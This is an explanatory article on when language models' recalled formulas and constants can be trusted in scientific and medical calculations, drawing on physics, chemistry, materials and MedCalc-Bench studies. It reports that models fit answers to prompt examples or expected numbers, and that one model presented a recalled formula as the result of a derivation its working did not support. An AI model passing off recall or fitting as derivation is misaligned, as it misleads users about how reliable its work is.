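# Using language models for scientific calculation: when to rely on recall and when to verify

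## Recall, derivation and fitting

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, on a vast body of writing. The network repeatedly predicts the next word, and after each prediction the training procedure changes the numbers slightly to make the true continuation more likely. Further training teaches the network to answer questions, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people use it through a chat window. Scientists, engineers and clinicians now ask these systems for quantities such as a drug concentration, a settling speed or the time an object takes to cool.

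Newton's law of cooling appears in many textbooks, lecture notes and web pages. A model trained on them will complete "Newton's law of cooling states that" with the right equation because that is by far the most likely continuation. The model does not need to derive the equation from the flow of heat. Similarly, many people can write down the quadratic formula correctly without being able to prove it.

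Models remember some formulas better than others. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the name and unit of a target quantity and a list of input variables, but no data, and asked for the standard formula as a short program. They counted a formula as remembered when at least three of five attempts had the same structure as the published one. OpenAI's GPT-6 reproduced 76% of a collection of textbook formulas, but only 33.9% of the formulas taken from research papers.

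### Three routes to a number

Recall means producing a formula, constant or value from what the model learned in training. Derivation means reaching a result by valid steps from stated laws and inputs. Fitting means choosing a number or formula because it matches examples, data or an expected answer, without using the governing law.

Most real calculations mix recall and derivation. A model recalls a law and then derives a number with it, as an engineer would. Recall alone is enough for the melting point of lead, which anyone can look up, but not for a derived quantity, which the solver must compute from inputs and laws. For example, no handbook lists the time at which a particular object will reach 30 °C.

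### A cooling object

Suppose an object reads 80 °C at the start, 50 °C after 10 minutes and 35 °C after 20 minutes. When does it reach 30 °C? (A task of this form comes from Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, who studied what examples in a prompt do to a model's working.)

Under Newton's law of cooling, a body loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its own temperature and that of its surroundings. The temperature T after t minutes is then

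T = T_env + A·exp(−kt)

where T_env is the temperature of the surroundings, A is the body's excess over the surroundings at the start, and k is the cooling rate. The problem states none of these three. They are hidden parameters: quantities that the problem leaves out and that the solver must infer from the measurements first. So the work has two stages, one from the readings to the hidden parameters and one from the hidden parameters to the time.

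The equal spacing of the readings makes the first stage easy. Write r for exp(−10k), the factor by which the excess shrinks in ten minutes. Then

80 − T_env = A

50 − T_env = A·r

35 − T_env = A·r²

The square of the middle line equals the product of the outer two, since both come to A²r²:

(50 − T_env)² = (80 − T_env)(35 − T_env)

2500 − 100·T_env + T_env² = 2800 − 115·T_env + T_env²

15·T_env = 300

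T_env = 20

The surroundings are at 20 °C, so A = 80 − 20 = 60 and r = 30/60 = 1/2. The excess halves every ten minutes, which makes k = ln 2/10, or about 0.0693 per minute. At 30 °C the excess is 10 degrees, and the second stage is short:

10 = 60·exp(−kt)

exp(kt) = 6

t = ln 6/k = 10·ln 6/ln 2 ≈ 25.85 minutes

That is 25.8 to one decimal place (25.8496 to four). Rounding k to 0.0693 before dividing gives 25.9, a harmless difference here.

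Extending a straight line through the last two readings gives a different answer. Between those readings the temperature fell by 15 degrees in 10 minutes, or 1.5 degrees a minute. Another 5 degrees at that rate takes 5/1.5 = 3.3 minutes, so the line reaches 30 °C at 23.3 minutes. This is too early. The object is still at 31.9 °C then, because cooling slows as the object approaches room temperature, while the line assumes a constant rate. The error is easy to miss because the estimate falls after the last reading, as it must, and is within 10% of the right answer.

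Fitting the data more closely does not solve the problem. The parabola T = 80 − 3.75t + 0.075t² passes through all three readings exactly, but its lowest point is 33.1 °C, so according to this formula the object never reaches 30 °C.

Straight-line approximations can still be useful. By a common rule of thumb, a dead body cools by 2 °C in the first hour and 1 °C an hour after that. This rule replaces a curve of the same general kind with straight segments, and it works well enough until the body nears the temperature of its surroundings. Errors arise when a user mistakes a fit for a derivation and relies on it where the two give different results, as they would here for a target temperature closer to 20 °C.

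### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

A zero-shot prompt states the problem without giving examples. The cooling question is a zero-shot prompt if sent unchanged. Many users add bare or worked examples in the hope of better answers. A bare example gives only an input and its answer, such as readings of 100, 60 and 40 °C and the answer 30 minutes. A worked example adds the full derivation: the surroundings are at 20 °C, the excess over that temperature halves every ten minutes, and an excess of 80 degrees needs three halvings to fall to 10, so the answer is 30 minutes.

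Examples that show answers without working give a model a second way to fit. Suppose the prompt also includes an object that read 60, 40 and 30 °C, with the answer 20 minutes. The last readings in the two examples are 40 and 30, and the answers are 30 and 20 minutes. The new object's last reading is 35, halfway between, so interpolation gives 25 minutes. That guess is less than a minute off, even though it doesn't use the law of cooling. An expected answer can have a similar effect. If a user mentions that a colleague got "about 23 minutes", the model can fit its steps to that number.

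Written reasoning, which researchers also call chain of thought, is the steps a model writes out before or with its answer. Thinking mode is a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI says its reasoning models reason internally before they respond. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes a process that includes restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that fail. Recent Claude models do this by default, and users cannot turn it off on several of them.

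Anthropic never returns a model's raw reasoning, only a summary written by a different model, and for its recent models it omits even the summary unless a developer asks for it. A tidy solution in the answer may therefore be a write-up of work done in the hidden reasoning, and the reader cannot compare the two.

Recall, derivation and fitting can look alike on the page. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to derive the central charge, a quantity in quantum field theory (the mathematics behind particle physics) that depends in this problem on a parameter λ. The last expression in the displayed working simplifies to a constant and would make the central charge 2 whatever the value of λ. The next line gives the correct formula in λ anyway, with a remark about careful sign tracking "which many references confirm".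 The model presented the formula as the result of a derivation but probably recalled it from memory.

A solution to the cooling problem can likewise state Newton's law correctly and then give a time that the model got by interpolating between examples. A reader who checks only that the solution starts with the right law will accept it.

### Where an answer can fail

A wrong time for the cooling object can have at least five causes. Each row below changes only one thing in the problem or its solution.

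| Where it fails | What happens in the cooling problem | Answer given | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | The solver uses decay towards zero, T = A·exp(−kt), through the last two readings | 24.3 min | 25.8 min |
| Right formula outside its range | Someone switches off a fan at 20 minutes and k halves, but the solver keeps the old k | 25.8 min | 31.7 min |
| Wrong convention or sign | The solver takes A as the starting temperature, 80, and solves 10 = 80·exp(−kt) | 30.0 min | 25.8 min |
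| Wrong input | The solver copies the second reading as 55 °C | 22.9 min | 25.8 min |
| Wrong arithmetic | The solver takes the base-10 logarithm of 6 in place of the natural one | 11.2 min | 25.8 min |

Only the arithmetic slip is obvious from the final answer, which contradicts the reading of 50 °C at ten minutes. Miscopying that reading as 55 makes the calculated temperature of the surroundings −45 °C. A reader who sees the hidden parameters will notice the error, but "22.9 minutes" alone gives no reason to suspect it.

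A standard formula is the usual textbook relation for a problem, and its range of validity is the set of physical conditions under which it holds. Newton's law of cooling with a constant k works well for an object in a steady draught, but it is only approximate in still air, where rising warm air drives the flow and the flow weakens as the object cools. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, assembled 72 cases of this kind from atmospheric and environmental science. In one, the standard linear formula for the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide gives 6.72 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 4.35. In another, the standard formula gives 38.9 mm of snowmelt, but the correct value is 28.2 mm because some of the heat must first warm the snow to 0 °C. The arithmetic behind the wrong values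 is correct, so rerunning it in code would not help.

Errors of convention are harder to spot, because the law is right and most of the working often is too. Jang and colleagues describe a problem about how long a sediment takes to settle after a change in depth. The model recalled the right law but subtracted the change where the problem's convention was to add it, and got 66.61 instead of 197.73. Liu and colleagues report that the open model Kimi K3 derived the expression the problem called for, then multiplied it by the charge e to convert it to the more usual normalisation. The problem had specified a different normalisation, so the final answer was wrong.

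The mix of errors depends on the model. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of test problems drawn from research in theoretical physics, classifies 211 wrong answers from five models on its tasks of reproducing results. Of these, 84 were calculation errors, including errors in algebra and signs, and 70 were conceptual errors, in which the model misused an object, assumption or formula. Another 47 answers were incomplete, and 10 left an inference unproved. Conceptual errors made up 24 of the 54 wrong answers from Kimi K2.6 but only 4 of the 31 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in field theory, where twelve models now score above 95%. Weaker models tend to apply the wrong physics, while stronger ones usually get the physics right but lose a factor, substitute a familiar result or answer a slightly different question. If that pattern holds, the best models' remaining mistakes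 are the ones a quick reading is least likely to catch.

A single error in a long solution can make the final answer wrong. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) graded 18 models on Olympiad physics problems, scoring the steps separately from the final answers. Every model did better on the steps. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, scored 49.6% on its steps and got 28.1% of its final answers right.

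People disagree about whether and how users should check a model's calculations. Some would trust a strong model's recall for standard material, where the formula is familiar and the textbooks agree. Others would supply the formula themselves and have the model compute with it in code. A stricter view is that an expert should follow every step from the law to the number. Still others would not examine the steps and would test the result independently, for example with a measurement or a second method of calculation.

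## The case for relying on the model's memory

People who trust a model's recall have usually tried it on problems they could already solve. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who studies black holes, used ChatGPT in early 2025 for editing and administrative work and did not expect it to help with calculations. OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) describes what changed his mind. He asked for the strength of the magnetic field at the edge of a black hole, starting from the Wald solution, a textbook model. The model wrote out the full derivation in seconds, where a beginning graduate student might need hours. Later he gave GPT-5 Pro an equation from his own research, and after about 18 minutes it returned symmetries he had spent months working on.

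Lupsasca has since joined OpenAI, and Adam Brown, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, also does research at Google DeepMind, so neither is a neutral source. Brown describes a more everyday use, though. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Physics Professors Are Using AI Models as Physics Tutors* quotes him as saying that a lot of physics professors use the models "just as personal tutors". A professor who learns a neighbouring field this way relies on the model's memory for the standard formulas, since the point of a tutor is to avoid having to look them up in a textbook.

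Researchers who spoke to Scientific American were more guarded. They valued a tireless assistant trained on a huge number of papers, but had also caught confident errors in its answers. An article from OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT "a strong algebra checker" and, for serious work, recommends connecting the model to software that physicists already trust.

The case for relying on the model's memory is therefore limited to formulas found in every textbook and constants listed in every handbook. If a strong model gets these right nearly every time, a user gains little by looking each one up. GPT-6 may do better on real questions than the 76% it scored on textbook formulas in the test by Huang and colleagues. That test gave the model only the names and units of the variables, whereas a real question usually also describes the situation, which narrows the choice of formula.

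### Thirty-five constants

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, asked four models for 35 physical constants, from famous to obscure, three times each. They checked the answers against the 2022 list from CODATA, the international body that recommends values for these constants. Since 2019 the international system of units has fixed seven constants exactly, including the speed of light and the elementary charge, and the exact values of others follow from these. For exact constants, a model could give fewer digits than CODATA, but every digit it gave had to be correct. For measured constants, its answer had to fall within the official uncertainty, or within the tiny change between the 2018 and 2022 lists if that was larger.

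Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all 35 constants right. The open models DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B missed three and four, scoring 91.4% and 88.6%.

The first round of marking had given a much lower score, 84% overall. The researchers then checked every flagged answer and traced about 23 of the roughly 29 apparent errors to the program that read the answers. For example, a model would correctly write the elementary charge as 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and the program would drop the exponent. Anyone who uses a script to read a model's answers can run into the same problem.

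The real errors were also mostly errors of scale. Qwen3-235B left the factor 10⁻⁸ off the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates the temperature of a surface to the heat it radiates. With the right constant, an ideal black surface at 300 K radiates 459 watts per square metre. Without the factor, the calculation gives 46 billion, which is easy to recognise as wrong. Another answer gave a value for the Josephson constant, which links voltage to frequency, that was off by a factor of a thousand. A third left the minus sign off the electron's g-factor, a measure of its magnetism. This error is harder to catch because many books quote the number without its sign.

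A model can score perfectly on 35 constants and still get others wrong. If it gets 8% of such constants wrong, it has about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score on this test. The three repeats add little evidence because they use the same constants.

One disagreement came from the answer key. The Sackur–Tetrode constant, which chemists use to calculate the entropy of a gas, has two official values, −1.1517 for a standard pressure of 100 kPa and −1.1649 for one atmosphere. The key used the older one-atmosphere convention, so models that gave the modern 100 kPa value were at first marked wrong. Even a model that remembers both values perfectly can't tell from memory alone which one the user needs.

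### Why common facts should be safer

A model can't work out the digits of the elementary charge or the half-life of an exotic nucleus from patterns in language, so these values must have appeared in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example of such facts and derives a lower bound on errors, building on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

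If we remove a random birthday statement from a model's training text, the remaining text lacks that fact only if it appeared once. The share of birthday statements whose fact appears only once therefore estimates how often the next statement from the same source would be new. A model whose probabilities match its training text must reserve about that much probability for birthdays that are not in the text. Nothing in the text distinguishes the right date for these from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to wrong dates. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

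The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the text. With s = 0.20, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms are 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With N = 10,000, the third term alone is 0.90, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

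The proof makes the strong assumptions that each question has a single right answer, random and unrelated to every other answer, and that the training text contains no mistakes and has only one way of writing each fact. The result concerns base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training. A developer can avoid the errors by making a model reply "I don't know", but this makes δ large.

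Scientific quantities fit these assumptions to varying degrees. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) restates Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, such as a novel's year of publication, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. The half-life of an exotic nucleus is close to arbitrary for this purpose, but the gas constant is systematic because it is the product of the Avogadro and Boltzmann constants: 6.02214076 × 10²³ × 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ = 8.31446. A textbook formula appears in thousands of documents, and a model can often derive it as well.

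The bound shows only that facts seen once cause errors. It does not prove that facts seen often are safe to rely on, although Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get them wrong. It also does not predict an error rate for any particular model. Experiments in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the general relation, but the size of the effect varied with the model and the data. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of the 2023 bound guarantees nothing when the body of text is large enough, unless one also assumes that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest.

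Direct tests of how frequency affects recall are more useful for deciding what to trust. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 results against library databases. They used the number of publications on a topic as a stand-in for its frequency in training text. In 37 of the 38 models, recall was better on topics with more publications. In the curve they fitted to 16 of the models, ten times as many publications multiplies the odds of accurate recall by about 1.6, and a model ten times larger multiplies them by about 4.4. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The researchers did not test numerical quantities, so applying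 the result to constants is an inference.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model may have stored a rare fact and still fail to recall it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four separate questions about it. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed. With thinking mode off, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Turning thinking mode on raised recall by 11 percentage points for the popular facts and 20 for the rare ones.

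The direction of the question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. So a model should answer "What is the melting point of gallium?" more reliably than "Which metal melts at 302.9 K?"

Not every study finds an effect of frequency. *MemoReason* (2026) tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on questions about real documents and about copies with the names changed. The model's advantage on the real documents showed no clear relation to how often the names in them appeared in its training text. This is weak evidence against the frequency argument, because the average frequency of a document's names is a poor measure of how often the training text states any one fact.

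### From element data to alloys

Polat and colleagues also asked their four models for the half-lives of 63 isotopes. The models were right 98% of the time on famous isotopes, 95% on common ones, 88% on rare ones and 44% on superheavy and exotic ones. Chemical formulas followed the same pattern. None of the formulas they gave for well-known compounds were wrong, but 58% were wrong for recent compounds, which include new drugs such as sotorasib.

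A model's accuracy on one kind of fact does not carry over to another. GPT-5.5 got 1% of its chemical formulas wrong but answered only 82% of the half-life questions correctly. Accuracy depends on how often the training text states the particular number, so a model can still get a less familiar property of a familiar substance wrong. The models gave seven wrong dipole moments (a measure of how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread) out of 56, all for well-known compounds such as nitrobenzene. They also got 31% of formation energies wrong, including table salt's.

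Language models can give a number even when a question has no answer. In *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025) asked small open models for the melting points of the elements. Larger models gave more correct values, but every model also gave a melting point for helium, which does not freeze at normal pressure, and for elements that decay too fast for anyone to measure. These were base models, far weaker than current products. Their prompt listed pi and the melting point of ice, each followed by a number, and they continued the pattern.

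Other quantities have several published values. Experiments that trap neutrons have put the neutron's lifetime at about 878 seconds, while some beam experiments have given about 888. When a value is revised, the old one also stays in print, and authors have had longer to copy it. This rarely matters for constants. The 2014 value of the Boltzmann constant, for example, differs from today's exact value by less than one part in a million. It matters more for material properties, whose values depend on how they were measured or computed. When Polat and colleagues compared the models' band gaps (the energy that frees an electron to move through a solid) with a database, 116 looked wrong, but 107 of those were correct experimental values. The database held computed values, which are 1 to 2 electronvolts lower.

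Alloys are harder still, because their properties depend on composition, heat treatment and history. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories*, built 200 tasks from published research, mainly on aluminium alloys and high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in large proportions. Eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, answered without tools or documents. They earned 92–99% of the available credit on the 49 calculations for which the question supplied every input, but 23–31% on the 476 numbers they had to supply themselves.

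Measurements showed that 57.8% of an iron–cobalt alloy had recrystallised, or formed new grains, after 300 seconds at 750 °C. Astra estimated 50%, Fable 80% and GPT-6 Sol 25%. Across 75 quantities that the researchers could compare for all eleven models, a typical estimate was out by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A model that has no stored value for an alloy can only estimate one from similar alloys, even when its answer reads like recall.

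A correct explanation is little assurance that the number is right. In a task about an aluminium alloy strengthened with titanium carbide, Astra and Fable both correctly described what the particles do. The clusters of particles were 6 micrometres apart, but Astra predicted 0.5 micrometres and Fable predicted 2. Each model met the standard for both prediction and mechanism on between one and four of the 136 tasks that asked for both.

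Averages can hide the worst of these errors. One task asked for a temperature correction for each of four compositions. The right answers were +61, +55, +36 and +5 K, and DeepSeek Pro answered −40 K for all four. The average size of its corrections, 40 K, is close to the true average of 39.25 K, but the average error is 79.25 K because every sign is wrong. An engineer who used these answers would adjust every temperature in the wrong direction and miss the differences between the compositions.

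### Telling a common fact from a rare one

The main objection to relying on recall is that users cannot tell which facts are rare. A model gives the half-life of carbon-14 and that of a superheavy isotope in the same tone. Kalai and colleagues partly attribute this to how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score on average.

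Users can roughly judge how many documents state a value by counting the conditions needed to specify it. A quantity that needs only a name, such as the mass of the proton, is probably in thousands of documents. Each further condition, such as an alloy's composition, a temperature or a number of hours in a furnace, reduces that number. A value that needs three or four conditions may be in only one document or none.

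Defenders of recall reply that a user in doubt can look the value up. An automatic search of the chemical database PubChem did find the correct formula for all 141 compounds that Polat and colleagues tried. But lookup works less well when the name doesn't fully specify what to look for. A similar search of a materials database for rutile, one crystal form of titanium dioxide, returned the structure of a different form.

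A model can also find a correct value and compare it with the wrong one. Dong and colleagues gave Fable a literature search and asked how much ageing, a heat treatment, strengthens an alloy. Fable found the correct final strength of 386 megapascals but compared it with a starting strength of 320 instead of 299, which makes the increase 21% instead of 29%.

Another option is to ask the question several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. When a model is guessing, its answers tend to differ. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Polat and colleagues drew eight answers to each question and flagged the question if no answer appeared more than twice. This caught 86% of the errors in the formulas of rare compounds.

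Disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong, though. Across all the chemical formulas, 60% of the alarms were for correct answers. For formation energies, the method flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values. With measured quantities, the spread among answers may be more informative than the alarm, because a wide spread shows that the model is estimating. Dong and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same 20 numerical questions three times each, and for each model they could compare all three answers on 19 questions. The answers agreed to within the margin for full marks on only seven questions for Astra and four for Opus.

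Agreement between answers is weaker evidence than it seems. The same check caught only 17% of the errors about crystal symmetry, perhaps because there are few likely answers and a model can repeat the same wrong one. Asking a second model helps less than asking a second person would, because the models learned from much of the same text. Repetition also cannot expose a wrong assumption that the model makes every time. For example, a model that assumes the standard pressure is one atmosphere will give −1.1649 for the Sackur–Tetrode constant however often the user asks.

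## The case for supplying the formula and computing in code

A user who puts the Sackur–Tetrode equation and the standard pressure into the prompt does not have to wonder which pressure the model will assume. Supporters of this approach would have a textbook or guideline supply the formula, the model find the inputs in the user's material, and an ordinary program do the calculation. For exact calculations, the review article *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* states that "validated tools should compute, whereas language models should route, explain, and contextualize".

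Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where few doctors memorise a scoring system such as APACHE II, which rates how ill an intensive-care patient is. Instead, they type the patient's values into a calculator on a website such as MDCalc.

### A kidney calculation, step by step

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a note about a 51-year-old man who weighs 49 kg and is 157 cm tall. His blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic visit on 28 July 2016 and 2.0 mg/dL when he came to the emergency department on 3 August. The task is to estimate his creatinine clearance, the volume of blood his kidneys clear of creatinine each minute, at his first admission to hospital.

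First, the user or a reference supplies the formula, here the Cockcroft–Gault equation:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The reference also gives the conditions. The result for a woman is multiplied by 0.85, and the calculation uses actual weight for a patient who weighs less than the ideal for their height. Supplying the reference removes errors of recall. A model working from memory might use the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, another standard formula for kidney function, which gives about 40 for this man instead of 30. It might also mistakenly apply the factor of 0.85 to him and get 25.7.

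Next, the model reads the note and lists the age, sex, height, weight and creatinine. The formula shows the model which values to find, but the model can still pick the wrong one. The open model GLM-4.7 mistook the clinic visit for an admission and used a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, which doubles the answer to 60.6 mL per minute. If the model writes each value beside its date, a reader can at least see the mistake.

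A program then checks that every input is present and has an acceptable unit. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 2.0 mg/dL is about 177 in that unit. Entering 177 in the formula without converting it gives a clearance of 0.34, so the program must convert it first. This step removes unit errors and missing inputs, but it can't detect a creatinine value taken from the wrong visit, because 1.0 and 2.0 mg/dL are both plausible.

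Finally, the program computes. The man's ideal weight is 50 + 2.3 × (61.81 − 60) = 54.2 kg, where 61.81 is his height in inches. He is lighter than that, so the program keeps 49 kg:

(140 − 51) × 49 / (72 × 2.0) = 4361/144 = 30.28 mL per minute

Computing in code removes arithmetic errors, which are more likely in formulas with powers and logarithms. The CKD-EPI equation, for example, raises 0.9938 to the power of the patient's age. For an age of 53, GLM-4.7 without tools got 0.7246, but the correct value is 0.7192.

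### What the tests on medical calculators found

The usual test is *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,047 questions based on 55 popular MDCalc calculators. Each question pairs a patient note, about 530 words long on average, with a request for one value. Thirty-six of the calculators are equations, and most of their answers must be within 5% of the reference. The other 19 add up points under a scoring rule, and their answers must match exactly.

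GPT-4, then one of the best models, answered 20.8% of questions correctly when it gave only an answer and 37.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Adding a worked example for the same calculator raised its score to 50.9%. Since a worked example shows the formula, this was early evidence that supplying the formula helps.

In March 2026, Krohn-Grimberghe tested the effect of supplying the formula, using a corrected version of the benchmark with 1,100 questions. The closed-book prompt contained only the note and the question, while the open-book prompt also contained the calculator's formula or scoring rules, with definitions and units. GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% closed-book to 81.5% open-book. GLM-4.7's score, on a sample of 275 questions, rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. Adding detailed instructions on how to choose the right visit and lay out the work made little difference.

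GLM-4.6V still got 198 questions wrong when given the formula and instructions. GPT-5.2, with thinking mode, search and tools, then solved 140 of them. If GPT-5.2 also solved every question that GLM-4.6V got right, the combined score would be 94.7%.

GLM-4.6V's closed-book score of 51.9% may overstate what it can do unaided, because both GLM models had access to Python in every condition and GLM-4.6V may have used it. The formulas in the prompt also came from the benchmark's own files, so part of the gain comes from knowing which version of a formula it uses for grading. Users need a particular version too, since a hospital that follows one version of a liver score doesn't want an answer from another.

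Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, tested the effects of supplying the formula and computing in code separately. They removed faulty questions, leaving 940, and built a system called MedRaC that retrieves the formula from a library and has the model write Python to apply it. The table gives their error counts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with and without each part. One answer can contain several errors.

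| Type of error | Neither | Formula only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Wrong unit conversion | 204 | 107 | 181 | 83 |
| Missing input | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Wrong clinical judgement | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

Supplying the formula and computing in code together reduced formula errors by 77.5% and arithmetic errors by 82.6%. Wrong values taken from the note fell by only 21.3%, and wrong clinical judgements by 26.9%. Code alone did not reduce formula errors and came with more missing and wrong inputs, perhaps because a model without the formula has no list of values to look for. These counts are approximate because another language model classified the errors, and its labels for the main types matched medical experts' labels only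 about three-quarters of the time.

A worked example is sometimes more useful to supply than a formula. On the scoring rules, GPT-4o got 62.2% right with a worked example and 51.0% with MedRaC. Wang and colleagues suggest that the worked example also shows how to turn the wording of a note into points, which the model has to work out itself when given only the rule. On the equations, MedRaC did better, with 64.4% right compared with 54.2% for the worked example.

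These models are old, and a stronger one might know the formulas already. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of a more recent model, GPT-5.5, which wrote a Python program for each of the 55 calculators. When it wrote them from memory, every program ran without an error message, but given the correct inputs, the programs answered only 74.5% of the questions correctly. When GPT-5.5 could look up the rules and repair each program against eight solved examples, this rose to 94.9%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lookup and how much from the repairs, and the solved examples also reveal the benchmark's rounding and format conventions.

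In the full system, a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, extracts the inputs, and the stored programs do the calculation. This system answered 86.7% of the 1,100 questions correctly, compared with 69.5% for the same small model trained to answer the questions directly. Dividing the work this way also means that GPT-5.5 writes each program only once, and that a hospital could run the small model on its own computers without sending patient notes elsewhere.

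Models can also reach this level without stored calculators. Anthropic has reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% on the corrected benchmark when it ran Python as it worked through each question. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell, Chu and colleagues, 2025) gives more support for purpose-built tools. It compared them with retrieval and with a general code interpreter over 10,000 trials. According to the review article, purpose-built calculators did best, cutting wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT models and from 88% to 16% for Llama models.

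A developer could instead train a model to remember the formulas. Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* with about 10,000 generated practice cases. They report large gains on a benchmark of 709 tasks, where the best model without this training had scored 31.1%. But a formula inside a trained network is hard to inspect, and the model may need retraining when a guideline changes, whereas a stored program needs only a one-line edit.

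### Choosing the formula and reading the note

Supplying the formula requires knowing which one is needed. A doctor may ask about a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding without naming the two scores that measure them. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, MedRaC scored 75.4% when the question named a single calculator, but 13.7% when it described a clinical goal that required several. On 62 cases in which one calculator needed the output of another, MedRaC retrieved no usable formula and scored zero. A system that first rewrote the question in clinical terms scored 59.5% on the questions that required several calculators. Even with a whole handbook pasted into the prompt, the model must still choose which formula to use.

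Once the formula is right, most of the difficulty is in extracting the inputs from the patient's note. Wrong inputs caused 80 of the 146 wrong answers from Zhong and colleagues' system. One question asked for a HEART score, which estimates the danger to a patient with chest pain. The note listed diabetes, high blood pressure and atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A doctor would infer high cholesterol from the prescription and count three risk factors, which are worth two points. The model recorded only the two stated conditions, which are worth one point, so the program returned 4 instead of 5.

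Small error rates for single inputs compound. The system extracted 97.5% of individual values correctly, and the 55 calculators need six inputs each on average. If errors fell at random, it would get all six right only 86% of the time. Wrong inputs actually spoiled about 7% of the answers, rather than 14%, either because errors cluster in difficult notes or because some make no difference to the result. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 69% for calculators with up to three inputs to 43% for those with more than seven.

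Sometimes the right response is to refuse. One MedCalc-Bench question asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar is low. The formula will still return a number. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) used patient records to test 16 leading agent systems, which can take actions such as searching a record. All of them gave definite answers too readily when the record did not support one. A completeness check helps if an input is missing, but a program cannot enforce the condition "only if blood sugar is high" until someone writes it into the calculator.

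### Mistakes in the reference

Krohn-Grimberghe checked all 55 official calculators behind MedCalc-Bench against the original publications, MDCalc and clinical guidelines, and fixed more than 20 errors. The kidney equation CKD-EPI divides creatinine by 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, but the program used 0.7 for men too. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9, this error lowers his estimated kidney function by 26%. Another program converted fentanyl patches to an equivalent dose of morphine with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, so a patch that delivers 25 micrograms an hour counted as 3.25 mg of morphine a day instead of 60 mg.

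A spelling mistake caused a similar error in the program for the Charlson index, which predicts survival from a patient's other illnesses. The program looked for an entry called "liver_diease", which didn't exist, so every patient with liver disease got no points for it. A faulty calculator repeats its error for every patient the error affects, whereas a model that recalls a formula incorrectly may get it right on the next attempt.

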